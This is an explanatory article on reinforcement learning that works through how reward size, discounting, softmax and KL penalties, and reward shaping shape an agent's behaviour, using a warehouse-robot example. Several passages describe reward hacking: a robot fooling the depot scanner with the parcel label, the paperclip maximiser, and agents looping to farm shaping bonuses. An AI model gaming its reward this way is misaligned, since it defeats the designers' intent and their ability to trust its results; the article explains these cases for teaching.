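# How reward magnitude relates to behavioural drive in reinforcement learning agents

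## Reward, value and drive in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from numerical feedback. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and after each step receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models this way.

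Reward magnitude is the size of the number an agent receives as reward. Behavioural drive, or drive for short, is the measurable strength with which an agent pursues an outcome. Using the term does not imply that the agent feels anything. Doubling a reward sometimes roughly doubles the effort an agent puts into getting it, but often it does not, and many of the reasons can be seen from the basic definitions alone.

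### A robot at a junction

A simple example is a delivery robot at a warehouse junction, carrying one parcel. It gets a reward of 0.5 for unloading at a depot two moves to the left, or 1 for unloading at a depot ten moves to the right. No other step gives a reward. The corridor is too narrow for the robot to turn round, and the run ends when it unloads the parcel.

The state is the information the robot uses to make its next decision, in this case its position. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as going left or right at the junction. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, under one policy the robot might go left at the junction nine times in ten.

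Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones usually counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, writes the return from time t as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at time t and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A reward k steps ahead therefore counts for γ^k times its face amount. Discounting keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends, and it generally favours finishing sooner. With γ at 0.99, in Murphy's example, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs fifteen steps and 0.84 to one that needs seventeen. One can also read the factor as a hazard, with 1 − γ as the chance that the whole interaction breaks off at the next step.

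With a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand depot has a value of 0.9¹⁰ × 1 = 0.349 when the robot is at the junction, and the left-hand depot has a value of 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405, so the depot with the smaller reward has the higher value. Raising the discount factor to 0.95 reverses the order, with values of 0.599 for the right-hand depot and 0.451 for the left-hand one.

| Discount factor | Right (reward 1, ten moves) | Left (reward 0.5, two moves) | Better direction |
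|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.125 | left |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.405 | left |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.451 | right |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.490 | right |

In every row, one reward is twice the other. The larger reward's value at the junction is 2γ⁸ times the smaller's. This ratio rises from less than 0.01 in the top row to about 1.85 in the bottom row, passing 1 when γ is about 0.917. Someone who knows both rewards but not the discount factor therefore cannot predict which way a well-trained robot will turn.

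The figures in the table are values. A value is the return expected from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state, given how the agent behaves afterwards. The agent usually has only a learned estimate of it, which can be wrong. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state under the current policy. If the robot turns left or right at random and γ is 0.9, the junction has a value of 0.377, and the advantage is +0.028 for going left and −0.028 for going right. An action can therefore lead to the biggest reward in the building and still have a negative advantage, because another action has a higher value.

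### What counts as drive

An agent's drive shows in which outcome it chooses, how quickly it pursues that outcome, how long it persists when the outcome fails to arrive, and how much effort or how many penalties it accepts along the way. These four signs can disagree because each also responds to something other than the worth of the outcome.

An agent's choice depends on how the estimated values of its available actions compare. A greedy robot always takes the action with the highest estimated value. When γ is 0.9, going left has the higher value by a margin of 0.056, so the robot goes left on every run. If the right-hand depot closed for good, the margin would rise to 0.405, and the robot would still go left on every run.

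How quickly an agent pursues a reward depends on whether delay reduces its return. Murphy gives an example with five cells in a line, where entering the cell at one end earns 1 and entering the cell at the other end finishes the run with nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going straight to the goal from the middle cell is worth 0.9, while starting the wrong way and turning back is worth 0.729. With γ at 1, both routes are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter one. Such an agent might wander, but it would still give up a great deal to avoid missing the goal.

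An agent's persistence depends partly on how fast it learns. Suppose the left-hand depot stops giving rewards, and after each trip the robot moves its estimate some fraction of the way towards the return it got. This fraction is the learning rate. With γ at 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, a greedy robot gives up on the left after one unrewarded trip. With a learning rate of 0.01, it gives up after fifteen, even though the rewards and starting estimates are the same. If an engineer freezes the policy before deployment, the robot keeps going left indefinitely.

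Suppose the robot loses some reward each time it enters the left-hand corridor. With the right-hand depot open, it stops going left once this penalty exceeds 0.056. If that depot is closed and the robot gains nothing by standing still, it accepts a penalty of up to 0.405. Both thresholds are valid measures of the penalty the robot will accept to reach the left-hand depot.

A claim that an agent is "strongly driven" is incomplete without the sign of the reward and the alternatives available to the agent at the time.

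### From reward to behaviour in four steps

The reward that an engineer specifies affects a learning agent's behaviour in four steps. The agent receives the reward, its value estimate changes, the learning algorithm updates the policy, and the policy produces an action. (Some methods merge the middle two steps by choosing actions directly from the value estimates.) At every step, something can make the strength of the behaviour disproportionate to the size of the reward.

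Delay reduces the weight of the reward itself. The right-hand depot is eight moves farther away than the left-hand one, so at a discount factor of 0.9 its reward has 57 per cent less weight than it would at the left-hand depot's distance. This would be true even if the agent knew the building perfectly.

Real agents have to estimate, and their estimates can be badly off for a long time. A common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate for a state a little after every move:

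V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate for the current state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward and η (eta) is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. If all the robot's estimates start at zero and its two options at the junction are corrected in the same way, the first delivery on the right changes only the estimate at the depot. The second trip passes some of that change back to the previous cell, and each later trip passes it one cell further back along the corridor. The estimate for turning right at the junction therefore stays at zero until the eleventh trip, while the estimate for turning left changes on the third.

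This matters most when γ is 0.95 and right is the better way. After a handful of trips in each direction, the robot's estimates favour the left, and if it follows them it may never go right often enough to correct the mistake. Designers therefore make agents explore, which means taking some actions that do not look best at the time. They can also use Monte Carlo estimation, which updates the estimates from the whole return after the run ends. This method updates the junction's estimate after the first trip, but Murphy points out that such estimates have very high variance because each return combines the effects of many random events.

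Many algorithms adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of actions with a negative one. The reward then affects the update only through the advantage. As the robot comes to turn left nearly every time (γ at 0.9 again), the value of the junction climbs towards 0.405 and the advantage of turning left shrinks towards zero. The depot still gives a reward of 0.5 on each visit and the robot's preference for turning left is as strong as it can get, but the reward now barely changes the policy. Some algorithms also rescale the advantages. Group normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean reward of a group of attempts from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so making every reward ten times as large can leave the update unchanged.

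The policy's last step is to turn its estimates into an action, and Murphy compares two of the rules for doing so. An ε-greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a small fraction ε (epsilon) of the time, when it picks at random. A Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability but favours the higher-valued ones, and a parameter called the temperature sets how strongly. If two actions have estimated values of 1 and 9, an ε-greedy policy with ε at 0.1 picks the better one 95 per cent of the time, and it does the same if the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1. A Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 1 picks the better action almost every time in the first case but only 55 per cent of the time in the second.

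Under a greedy rule, drive as measured by choice jumps at a threshold rather than growing steadily with reward. With γ at 0.9, raising the right-hand reward from 1 to 1.1 has no effect on where a fully trained greedy robot goes, but raising it to 1.17 makes the robot go right every time. An experimenter who tried only one of these increases would conclude that the robot was either indifferent to the size of the reward or extremely sensitive to it, depending on which increase they tried.

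Internal state can also change an agent's behaviour while rewards stay the same. If the policy also takes the robot's battery charge as an input, the robot may go right on a full battery and left on a low one, even though the reward at each depot hasn't changed. Similarly, a hungry rat runs faster than a sated one to food that both have learned to find.

### What the agent is pursuing

The example so far has assumed that the robot pursues the depots. Whether it does is a separate question from how strongly it pursues them, and both are separate from whether it pursues the reward signal itself. People who discuss the motives of trained agents easily confuse these three questions.

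A robot that trained with γ at 0.95 and now turns right on every run may be pursuing the depot that gives a reward of 1. It may equally have learned only to turn right, since that depot was always on the right during training. Swapping the two depots would separate these possibilities, provided the robot could see the swap from the junction. A toll would not separate them, because a robot with a fixed habit of turning right might also accept a high toll. The toll would then measure something other than how strongly the robot pursues the depot.

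Suppose the reward comes from a scanner at the depot that reads the parcel's label. A robot that pursued the reward signal would hold the label up to the scanner without unloading the parcel, if it found that this worked, and would follow the scanner if somebody moved it to an empty room. The framework does not guarantee that an agent will have this aim. In Murphy's general scheme, the policy takes as input the agent's internal state, which changes with its observations and actions. The reward goes into a different component, the algorithm that adjusts the policy's parameters. Such an agent need never observe its reward, and it can go on behaving as before when training is over and no reward arrives. To pursue the signal, it would have to have learned something about where the signal comes from. Acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, rather than pursuing the task, is usually called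 reward-seeking.

Reward hacking is a wider term, which Murphy applies to cases where the designer has specified the reward badly and the agent gets a lot of it by doing something nobody intended. In a standard example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. This agent is better described as pursuing paper clips far too hard than as chasing its reward signal. The motive of the robot with the scanner is ambiguous, because it might have found the trick with the label by chance, and training might have strengthened the habit, without the robot representing reward in any form.

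The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the well-known claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if it is true, the hypothesis concerns how a goal can be written down and does not identify which goal a particular agent learned in training.

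A reward is defined only as a number and its place in a calculation, so it is not pleasure by definition, though the comparison may help a beginner. For example, two engineers might each train an agent to find the shortest path to a goal. One gives the agent −1 for every step until it arrives. The other gives nothing on the way and 1 at the end, with a discount factor below 1. The best policy is the same in both cases, and the finished agents may behave identically. If the numbers were pleasure and pain, the first agent would have suffered throughout the journey, while the second would have felt neither until a pleasant end. Even in animals, which do show signs of enjoyment, neuroscientists distinguish the pleasure of receiving a reward from the pull that the reward or its cue exerts, which they call incentive salience or "wanting".

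## When multiplying rewards changes behaviour: the mathematical results

A reward is only a number, so an engineer has to choose its units. The depots in the robot example could give rewards of 0.5 and 1, 5 and 10, or 500 and 1,000. The choice doesn't affect an agent that always takes the best action. But if an agent chooses at random with a preference for better actions, larger numbers can take it from near indifference between the depots to almost always choosing the better one.

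### Multiplying every reward, or only some

Suppose an engineer multiplies every reward by the same positive constant c, the reward scale. The return of any run becomes

c r₀ + γ c r₁ + γ² c r₂ + … = c (r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …)

which is c times the old return. A policy's expected return is an average over runs, so it also becomes c times what it was. If one policy did at least as well as another before the change, it still does, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number preserves it. A policy that was at least as good as every alternative therefore remains so, and the set of optimal policies stays the same.

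*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) notes that multiplying rewards by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal, however the environment responds to the agent's actions. The ranking of all the other policies also stays the same. The constant must be positive because zero would make every policy equally good and a negative number would reverse the ranking.

With a discount factor of 0.9, going left has a value of 0.405 and going right has a value of 0.349, so a greedy robot goes left. Multiplying both depot rewards by ten raises these values to 4.05 and 3.49, and the robot still goes left. Multiplying only the right-hand reward by ten raises the value of going right to 3.49 but leaves the value of going left at 0.405, so the robot goes right.

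An engineer can easily make this kind of partial change by accident. If the engineer multiplies the depot rewards by ten but forgets to multiply the penalty for entering the left-hand corridor, the largest penalty the robot will accept with both depots open rises from 0.056 to 0.56. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot would avoid the corridor before the change and enter it afterwards.

### Adding a constant to every reward

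Adding the same number k to every reward looks just as innocent. Over a run of n steps it adds

k (1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = k (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

to the return. In a task that never ends, this comes to k/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the ranking stays the same. The same is true if every run has the same fixed length. When the agent's choices affect the length of the run, however, a positive offset favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs.

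The robot's run takes three steps on the left (two moves and the unloading) and eleven on the right. With γ at 0.9, adding 0.02 to every step raises the left-hand value to 0.459 and the right-hand value to 0.486, so the robot now goes right. If the robot can also stand still, adding 0.12 to every step stops deliveries. Waiting forever is worth 0.12/(1 − 0.9) = 1.2, while unloading at the better depot is worth only 1.12 even when the robot is already there.

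A penalty per step has the opposite effect. With γ at 0.95 the robot prefers the right-hand depot, but a penalty of 0.03 per step lowers that depot's value to 0.340 and the left-hand depot's to 0.366, so the robot switches to the left-hand one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats the harmless case as an instance of potential-based shaping. This method assigns each state a number called a potential, and adds to the reward at each step the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one. If every state has the same potential, the added reward is the same on every step. The paper's definition requires a potential of zero in terminal states, where a run has ended, so this reasoning does not cover the robot. Formally, a terminal state leads back to itself forever with a reward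 of zero. If the engineer also added the 0.02 to those imaginary steps, every run would gain the same total and the offset would be harmless again.

### Policies that choose at random

A softmax policy, which the previous section called a Boltzmann policy, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's value and T is the temperature. For two actions a and b, the ratio of the probabilities is

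P(a) / P(b) = exp[(Q(a) − Q(b)) / T]

The ratio depends only on the gap in value divided by the temperature, so adding the same amount to both values does not change it. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the gap by c, which has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by c.

An agent makes a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0.9 at a temperature of 0.1. The gap between the rewards equals the temperature, so the odds in favour of the better action are e to 1, and the agent chooses it 73.1 per cent of the time. Multiplying both rewards by ten, to 10 and 9, makes the gap ten times the temperature. The odds rise to about 22,000 to 1, and the agent chooses the better action over 99.99 per cent of the time. Dividing the original rewards by ten, to 0.1 and 0.09, lowers the figure to 52.5 per cent.

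In tasks with several steps, researchers use two versions of this rule. A Boltzmann-rational policy applies the softmax to the values that the actions would have if the agent behaved optimally afterwards. A maximum-entropy policy maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness at every step. The bonus is α (alpha) times the entropy of the agent's choice, which is highest when all the actions are equally likely. Multiplying both the rewards and α by ten multiplies the objective by ten and leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy depends on the size of the rewards relative to α.

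Changing the reward scale can reverse a maximum-entropy agent's preference. Suppose action A ends the run with a reward of 1, while action B leads to a choice between four buttons, each of which ends the run with a reward of 0.9. With α at 0.1 and no discounting, the choice of four buttons adds 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139 to the value of B. B is then worth 1.039, and the agent takes it about 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes A worth 10 and B worth 9.139, and the agent now takes A 99.98 per cent of the time.

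A Boltzmann-rational agent always gives the optimal action the highest probability, so rescaling the reward can only change how strongly it prefers that action. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum-entropy policies do not always give the optimal action the highest probability.

### Policies tied to a reference

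Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually start from a model that already writes sensibly and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The usual penalty is β (beta) times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If π₀ is the reference policy and R(y) is the reward for output y, training aims to maximise

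Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β (log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and absorbing the constants into the normalisation, gives

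π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β)

The formula predates its use on language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that it always applies when the number of outputs is finite or the rewards have an upper limit.

Training multiplies the reference odds between two outputs by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. Suppose the reference policy produces the best output 1 per cent of the time, so its odds are 1 to 99, and every other output earns 1 less. With β at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 22,000, and the best output's probability rises to 99.6 per cent. With β at 0.5, training multiplies them by only 7.4, and the probability rises to about 7 per cent. The table gives the final probability for other starting points with the same reward gap of 1.

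| β | Reference probability 10% | Reference probability 1% | Reference probability 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 68.8% |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 60.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 2.7% | 0.03% |

Multiplying the rewards by five has the same effect as dividing β by five, so it moves the agent from the third row to the first. Knowing β is therefore little help in predicting how far a policy will move unless one also knows the reward scale. For this reason, *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) writes the reward scale and the penalty coefficient as separate parameters.

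The columns also show that outputs with the same reward can differ greatly in drive. At β = 0.2, an output that was fairly common under the reference policy comes to dominate, while an equally rewarded output that was very rare stays rare. Two outputs with equal rewards in the same task keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, however large the reward or small the penalty. An output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero.

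*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a term that favours what the reference policy already does. If the reference policy is uniform, that second term is constant and the rule becomes an ordinary softmax. For tasks with several steps, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works backwards from the last step to show that the best policy has the same exponential form at each one. In this case, the action's value, which includes the penalties still to come, replaces the reward in the formula.

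### Recovering reward sizes from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If two sets of rewards produce the same behaviour, observation cannot distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the rewards leave various kinds of evidence unchanged. Three of these changes matter here: multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the reward could be 1 in both, or 2 in one and 0 in the other.

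| Evidence | Multiplying all rewards | Potential-based shaping | Moving reward between chance outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| A softmax or maximum-entropy policy at a fixed temperature | can change it | no effect | no effect |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | no effect | can change them | can change them |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour | can change them | can change them | can change them |
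| Choices between lotteries over whole runs | no effect | no effect if all starting states have the same potential | can change them |

Optimal behaviour is the least informative about reward sizes. Skalse and colleagues prove that any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions optimal in every state leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This allows many changes besides the three in the table, such as making a bad action a thousand times worse. If the robot always goes left, an observer who knows that γ is 0.9 can conclude only that the left-hand reward is at least 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, of the right-hand one. An observer who wrongly assumed that γ was 0.95 would put the minimum at 66 per cent, although the left-hand reward is actually 50 per cent of the right-hand one.

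An observer can learn more from a softmax policy because the agent picks the worse action less often when the gap in value is larger. If an agent picks the better of two actions 73.1 per cent of the time, the gap between their values equals the temperature. An observer who knows the temperature can work out the gap, but one who doesn't cannot distinguish rewards of 1 and 0.9 at a temperature of 0.1 from rewards of 10 and 9 at a temperature of 1.

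This ambiguity is fairly mild. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who gets everything right except the temperature infers rewards that rank all policies correctly and are wrong only in scale. The observer can therefore recover the ratio of one value gap to another, but not the absolute size of either. Even with the right temperature, though, the observer cannot tell whether the agent received its reward all at once or in instalments, because shaping leaves the policy unchanged.

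Comparisons made by people follow the same pattern. Suppose a person prefers the stretch of behaviour with the higher return but makes softmax errors. When the person compares a single step that earns R with doing nothing, the probability P of preferring the step gives the reward directly:

R = T log[P / (1 − P)]

A person who never made mistakes would prefer the step every time, whether it earned 1 or 1,000. An observer can therefore learn more about the size of the reward from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones, provided that the errors have the assumed form, the observer knows the temperature, and there are enough comparisons to estimate P accurately.

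Perfect comparisons can still reveal the ratios between rewards. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ, so doing the first action twice ties with doing the second once. Changing the ratio of the two rewards would break the tie. Lotteries reveal ratios more generally. If a person is indifferent between a certain outcome and a gamble on two others, the odds of the gamble show where the value of the certain outcome lies between the values of the other two. Neither kind of evidence determines the overall scale of the rewards.

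Skalse and Abate prove that any way of choosing actions that varies smoothly with the rewards must respond to their scale for at least some rewards, unless it ignores rewards altogether. If scale has no effect, an agent behaves the same way after its rewards shrink by a factor of a thousand or a million. If its behaviour also varies smoothly, it must approach the behaviour the agent would have with no rewards as the rewards approach zero. Since the behaviour never changed as the rewards shrank, it must have been the no-reward behaviour from the start, whatever the rewards were. A greedy agent can respond to rewards and still ignore their scale because its choice jumps when one action's value overtakes another's.

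Skalse and Abate show that, for a wide class of models including all the policies in the table, rewards inferred in one environment are not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies in another with even slightly different dynamics. The same is true if the discount factor changes even slightly, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. This is a worst-case result, and an observer with other information that narrows down the possible rewards may do much better.

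### Learning, exploration and approximation

These theorems describe finished policies in an idealised setting. Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, an agent that sees the state it is in, and unlimited data. For optimal behaviour, they also assume that the observed policy takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would be consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

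An agent that is still learning can respond to the reward scale even if it always takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 1 for each direction, updates the estimate from the whole return after each trip with a learning rate of 0.5, and happens to go right first. With γ at 0.9 and the original rewards, both starting estimates are too high. Each trip lowers the estimate for the direction taken, so the robot tries both and eventually settles on left, the better direction.

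If the engineer multiplies the rewards by ten, the first trip returns 3.49 and raises the estimate for going right to 2.24. The robot then always goes right, so it never discovers that going left would return 4.05. The optimal policy has not changed, but the starting estimates encouraged exploration only when the rewards were small. If the estimates had started at zero, multiplying the rewards by ten would have multiplied every later estimate by ten and left the robot's choices unchanged. These results do not cover the further effects of reward scale that arise when training a neural network.

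Approximation causes a different problem for policies with a KL penalty. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, the formula keeps the relative frequencies of the correct answers the same however small β is. But a real model may be unable to represent that distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such a model can much more easily learn to give one correct answer nearly every time, and that a small β will push training towards this solution. This prediction is qualitative, but it implies that a larger reward scale, which acts like a smaller β, could make a model's correct answers less varied, which the exact formula rules out.

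*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that, at the exact optimum, every output the reference policy allows keeps a probability above zero. That probability can be very small. In the earlier example with a reference probability of 1 per cent, lowering β to 0.05 leaves all the other outputs with a combined probability of about one in five million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising expected return itself, and describes the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning.

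Training may also end far from the optimum. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers varied how widely the reference policy's actions spread around its average behaviour, while keeping that average behaviour at 60 per cent of the best possible performance. As the spread approached zero, the KL penalty and the training updates became enormous, training became unstable, and the agent's returns fell. Since the average behaviour was equally good throughout, the failure came from the small spread.

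## Shaping rewards: extra reward that guides, and extra reward that becomes the goal

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an agent that starts by acting at random may rarely get there. Engineers often add smaller rewards, called shaping rewards, for making progress. These can speed up learning, but the agent may pursue them instead of the task.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows the same problem in a numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step in the right direction gives an extra 3, a step forward and a step back together give a net reward of 1. Without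 discounting, enough of these pairs give more total reward than reaching the goal. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball and may touch it repeatedly without ever trying to score.

### A checkpoint worth more than the goal

Suppose an agent starts one step away from a checkpoint, and the checkpoint is one step away from a goal that earns 1 and ends the run. From the checkpoint the agent can also step back to the start. The discount factor is 0.99, and an engineer adds a bonus of 0.1 for entering the checkpoint. An agent that goes back and forth for ever enters it every second step, so its return is

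0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

Going straight to the goal returns only 0.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09, so the best policy is to loop forever, even though the bonus is a tenth of the goal's reward. Going to the goal would be better only if the bonus were below about 0.02, or if the agent discounted more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent at the checkpoint can get 0.47 from looping or 1 from the goal, so it finishes the task.

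The engineer can keep the bonus and remove the loop by taking the bonus back when the agent leaves. This is what potential-based shaping, described in the previous section, does. In symbols, its reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ (phi) is the potential. If the checkpoint has a potential of 0.101 and the start and the goal have a potential of zero, entering the checkpoint still earns 0.1, but stepping back costs 0.101. Counted from the start, the discounted sum round the loop is 0.1 − 0.99 × 0.101 = 0.

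| | No bonus | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to checkpoint | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Checkpoint back to start | 0 | 0 | −0.101 |
| Checkpoint to goal | 1 | 1 | 0.899 |
| Return for going straight to the goal | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Return for looping for ever | 0 | 5.03 | 0 |

### Why a difference of potentials is harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy for any choice of potential. The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run of T steps:

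[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the run never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the term is zero provided that the final state has zero potential. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent's policy does not affect its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

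The same sum can start from any state and action. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s before shaping, its value afterwards is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not just the optimal one. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the differences between those values stay the same.

The size of a potential-based bonus therefore does not affect how strongly a fully trained agent pursues it. If the checkpoint had a potential of 1,000, the agent would receive a reward of 990 for entering it and −999 for the step from there to the goal. The return for going straight to the goal would still be 0.99. Somebody who saw only the 990 might wrongly conclude that the agent had a strong drive to reach checkpoints.

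### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential-based form is necessary, "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. A shaping reward without this form changes the optimal policy for some environment and some original reward, but not necessarily in the engineer's environment. For example, a plain bonus of 0.01 at the checkpoint lacks this form but is too small to make the agent loop.

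The original proof allows for environments in which any action might lead from any state to any other. Engineers usually know more than this. In a grid world, they may be unsure where the walls are but know that the agent can't jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is still the only safe kind of additive shaping under such partial knowledge, provided that wherever a state might lead to two different next states, the agent can choose between them in at least one of the possible environments. An engineer who knows the environment completely can also use the wider set of safe changes that Skalse and colleagues identified.

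### Stronger pursuit early in training

If shaping does not change the optimal policy, its benefit has to come during learning. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011, first published in 2003) that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates.

The proof compares two agents that use Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action. One agent gets shaping rewards and starts with estimates Q(s, a). The other gets no shaping rewards and starts with Q(s, a) + Φ(s). After a step from s to s′ with reward r, each agent moves its estimate by a fraction of its error, and the two errors are

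- with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
- with raised starting estimates: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so after the same experience both agents have made the same changes and their estimates still differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. A greedy, ε-greedy or softmax policy depends only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the two agents choose each action with the same probability.

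In the checkpoint example, suppose the shaped agent's estimates all start at zero and its learning rate is 0.5. Its first step to the checkpoint raises the estimate for that step to 0.05. If it then steps back, the estimate for stepping back falls by 0.026, so the next time it reaches the checkpoint it prefers stepping to the goal, which it has not yet tried. An unshaped agent whose estimates at the checkpoint start at 0.101 makes the same two changes. An agent with neither the shaping reward nor the higher starting estimates learns nothing from these moves because it has not yet received a reward.

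A badly chosen potential can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that when the starting estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In a deterministic environment, high starting estimates keep this time polynomial. Potentials can therefore make an agent much more or less eager to explore somewhere early on without changing its eventual preference.

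*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the theorem assumes that both agents have the same sequence of experiences. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds for agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action, because two agents that act with the same probabilities also gather experience with the same probabilities. The equivalence is less certain to hold for neural networks, where updating one estimate also changes others and engineers cannot easily choose the starting values. It also fails if the potential changes during training, even when the optimal policy stays the same.

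### Where the guarantee breaks down

The cancellation in the proof leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which is a problem if runs can end in states with different potentials. Suppose the agent could also leave from the start state through an exit that gives no reward of its own but has a potential of 2. Leaving at once would return 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, twice as much as going to the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the rule that terminal states must have zero potential also applies to the state in which a time limit ends a training run.

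Even with the right terminal potentials, the guarantee doesn't cover how long learning takes. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid and used the true optimal values as the potential, which should be the best possible guidance. Every optimal action then has a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action has a negative one. An agent whose estimates all started at 1 had to try every action, perhaps several times, to find the best one. An agent whose estimates all started at −1 could settle on whichever poor action it tried first. Neither agent converged within 100,000 steps, whereas one whose estimates started at zero converged quickly.

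This happens because, in the first update, an estimate that starts at Q₀ rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Müller and Kudenko therefore propose shifting the potential of every non-terminal state by a constant that cancels the effect of the starting estimates and any fixed reward per step. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, each step gives a reward of −1. The shift that cancelled this penalty gave the most reliable results over ten training runs.

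The repair worked less well in a grid world with a penalty of 1 per step. With γ at 0.95 and starting estimates of zero, the formula lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. The agent then earns between 19 and 20 from shaping alone wherever an episode ends, even if it ends only because it hit the 250-step limit. In some training runs the agent found the goal very quickly, while in others it kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had been cut off. With unlimited training it would eventually have found the goal often enough to correct this, but the experiment stopped before then.

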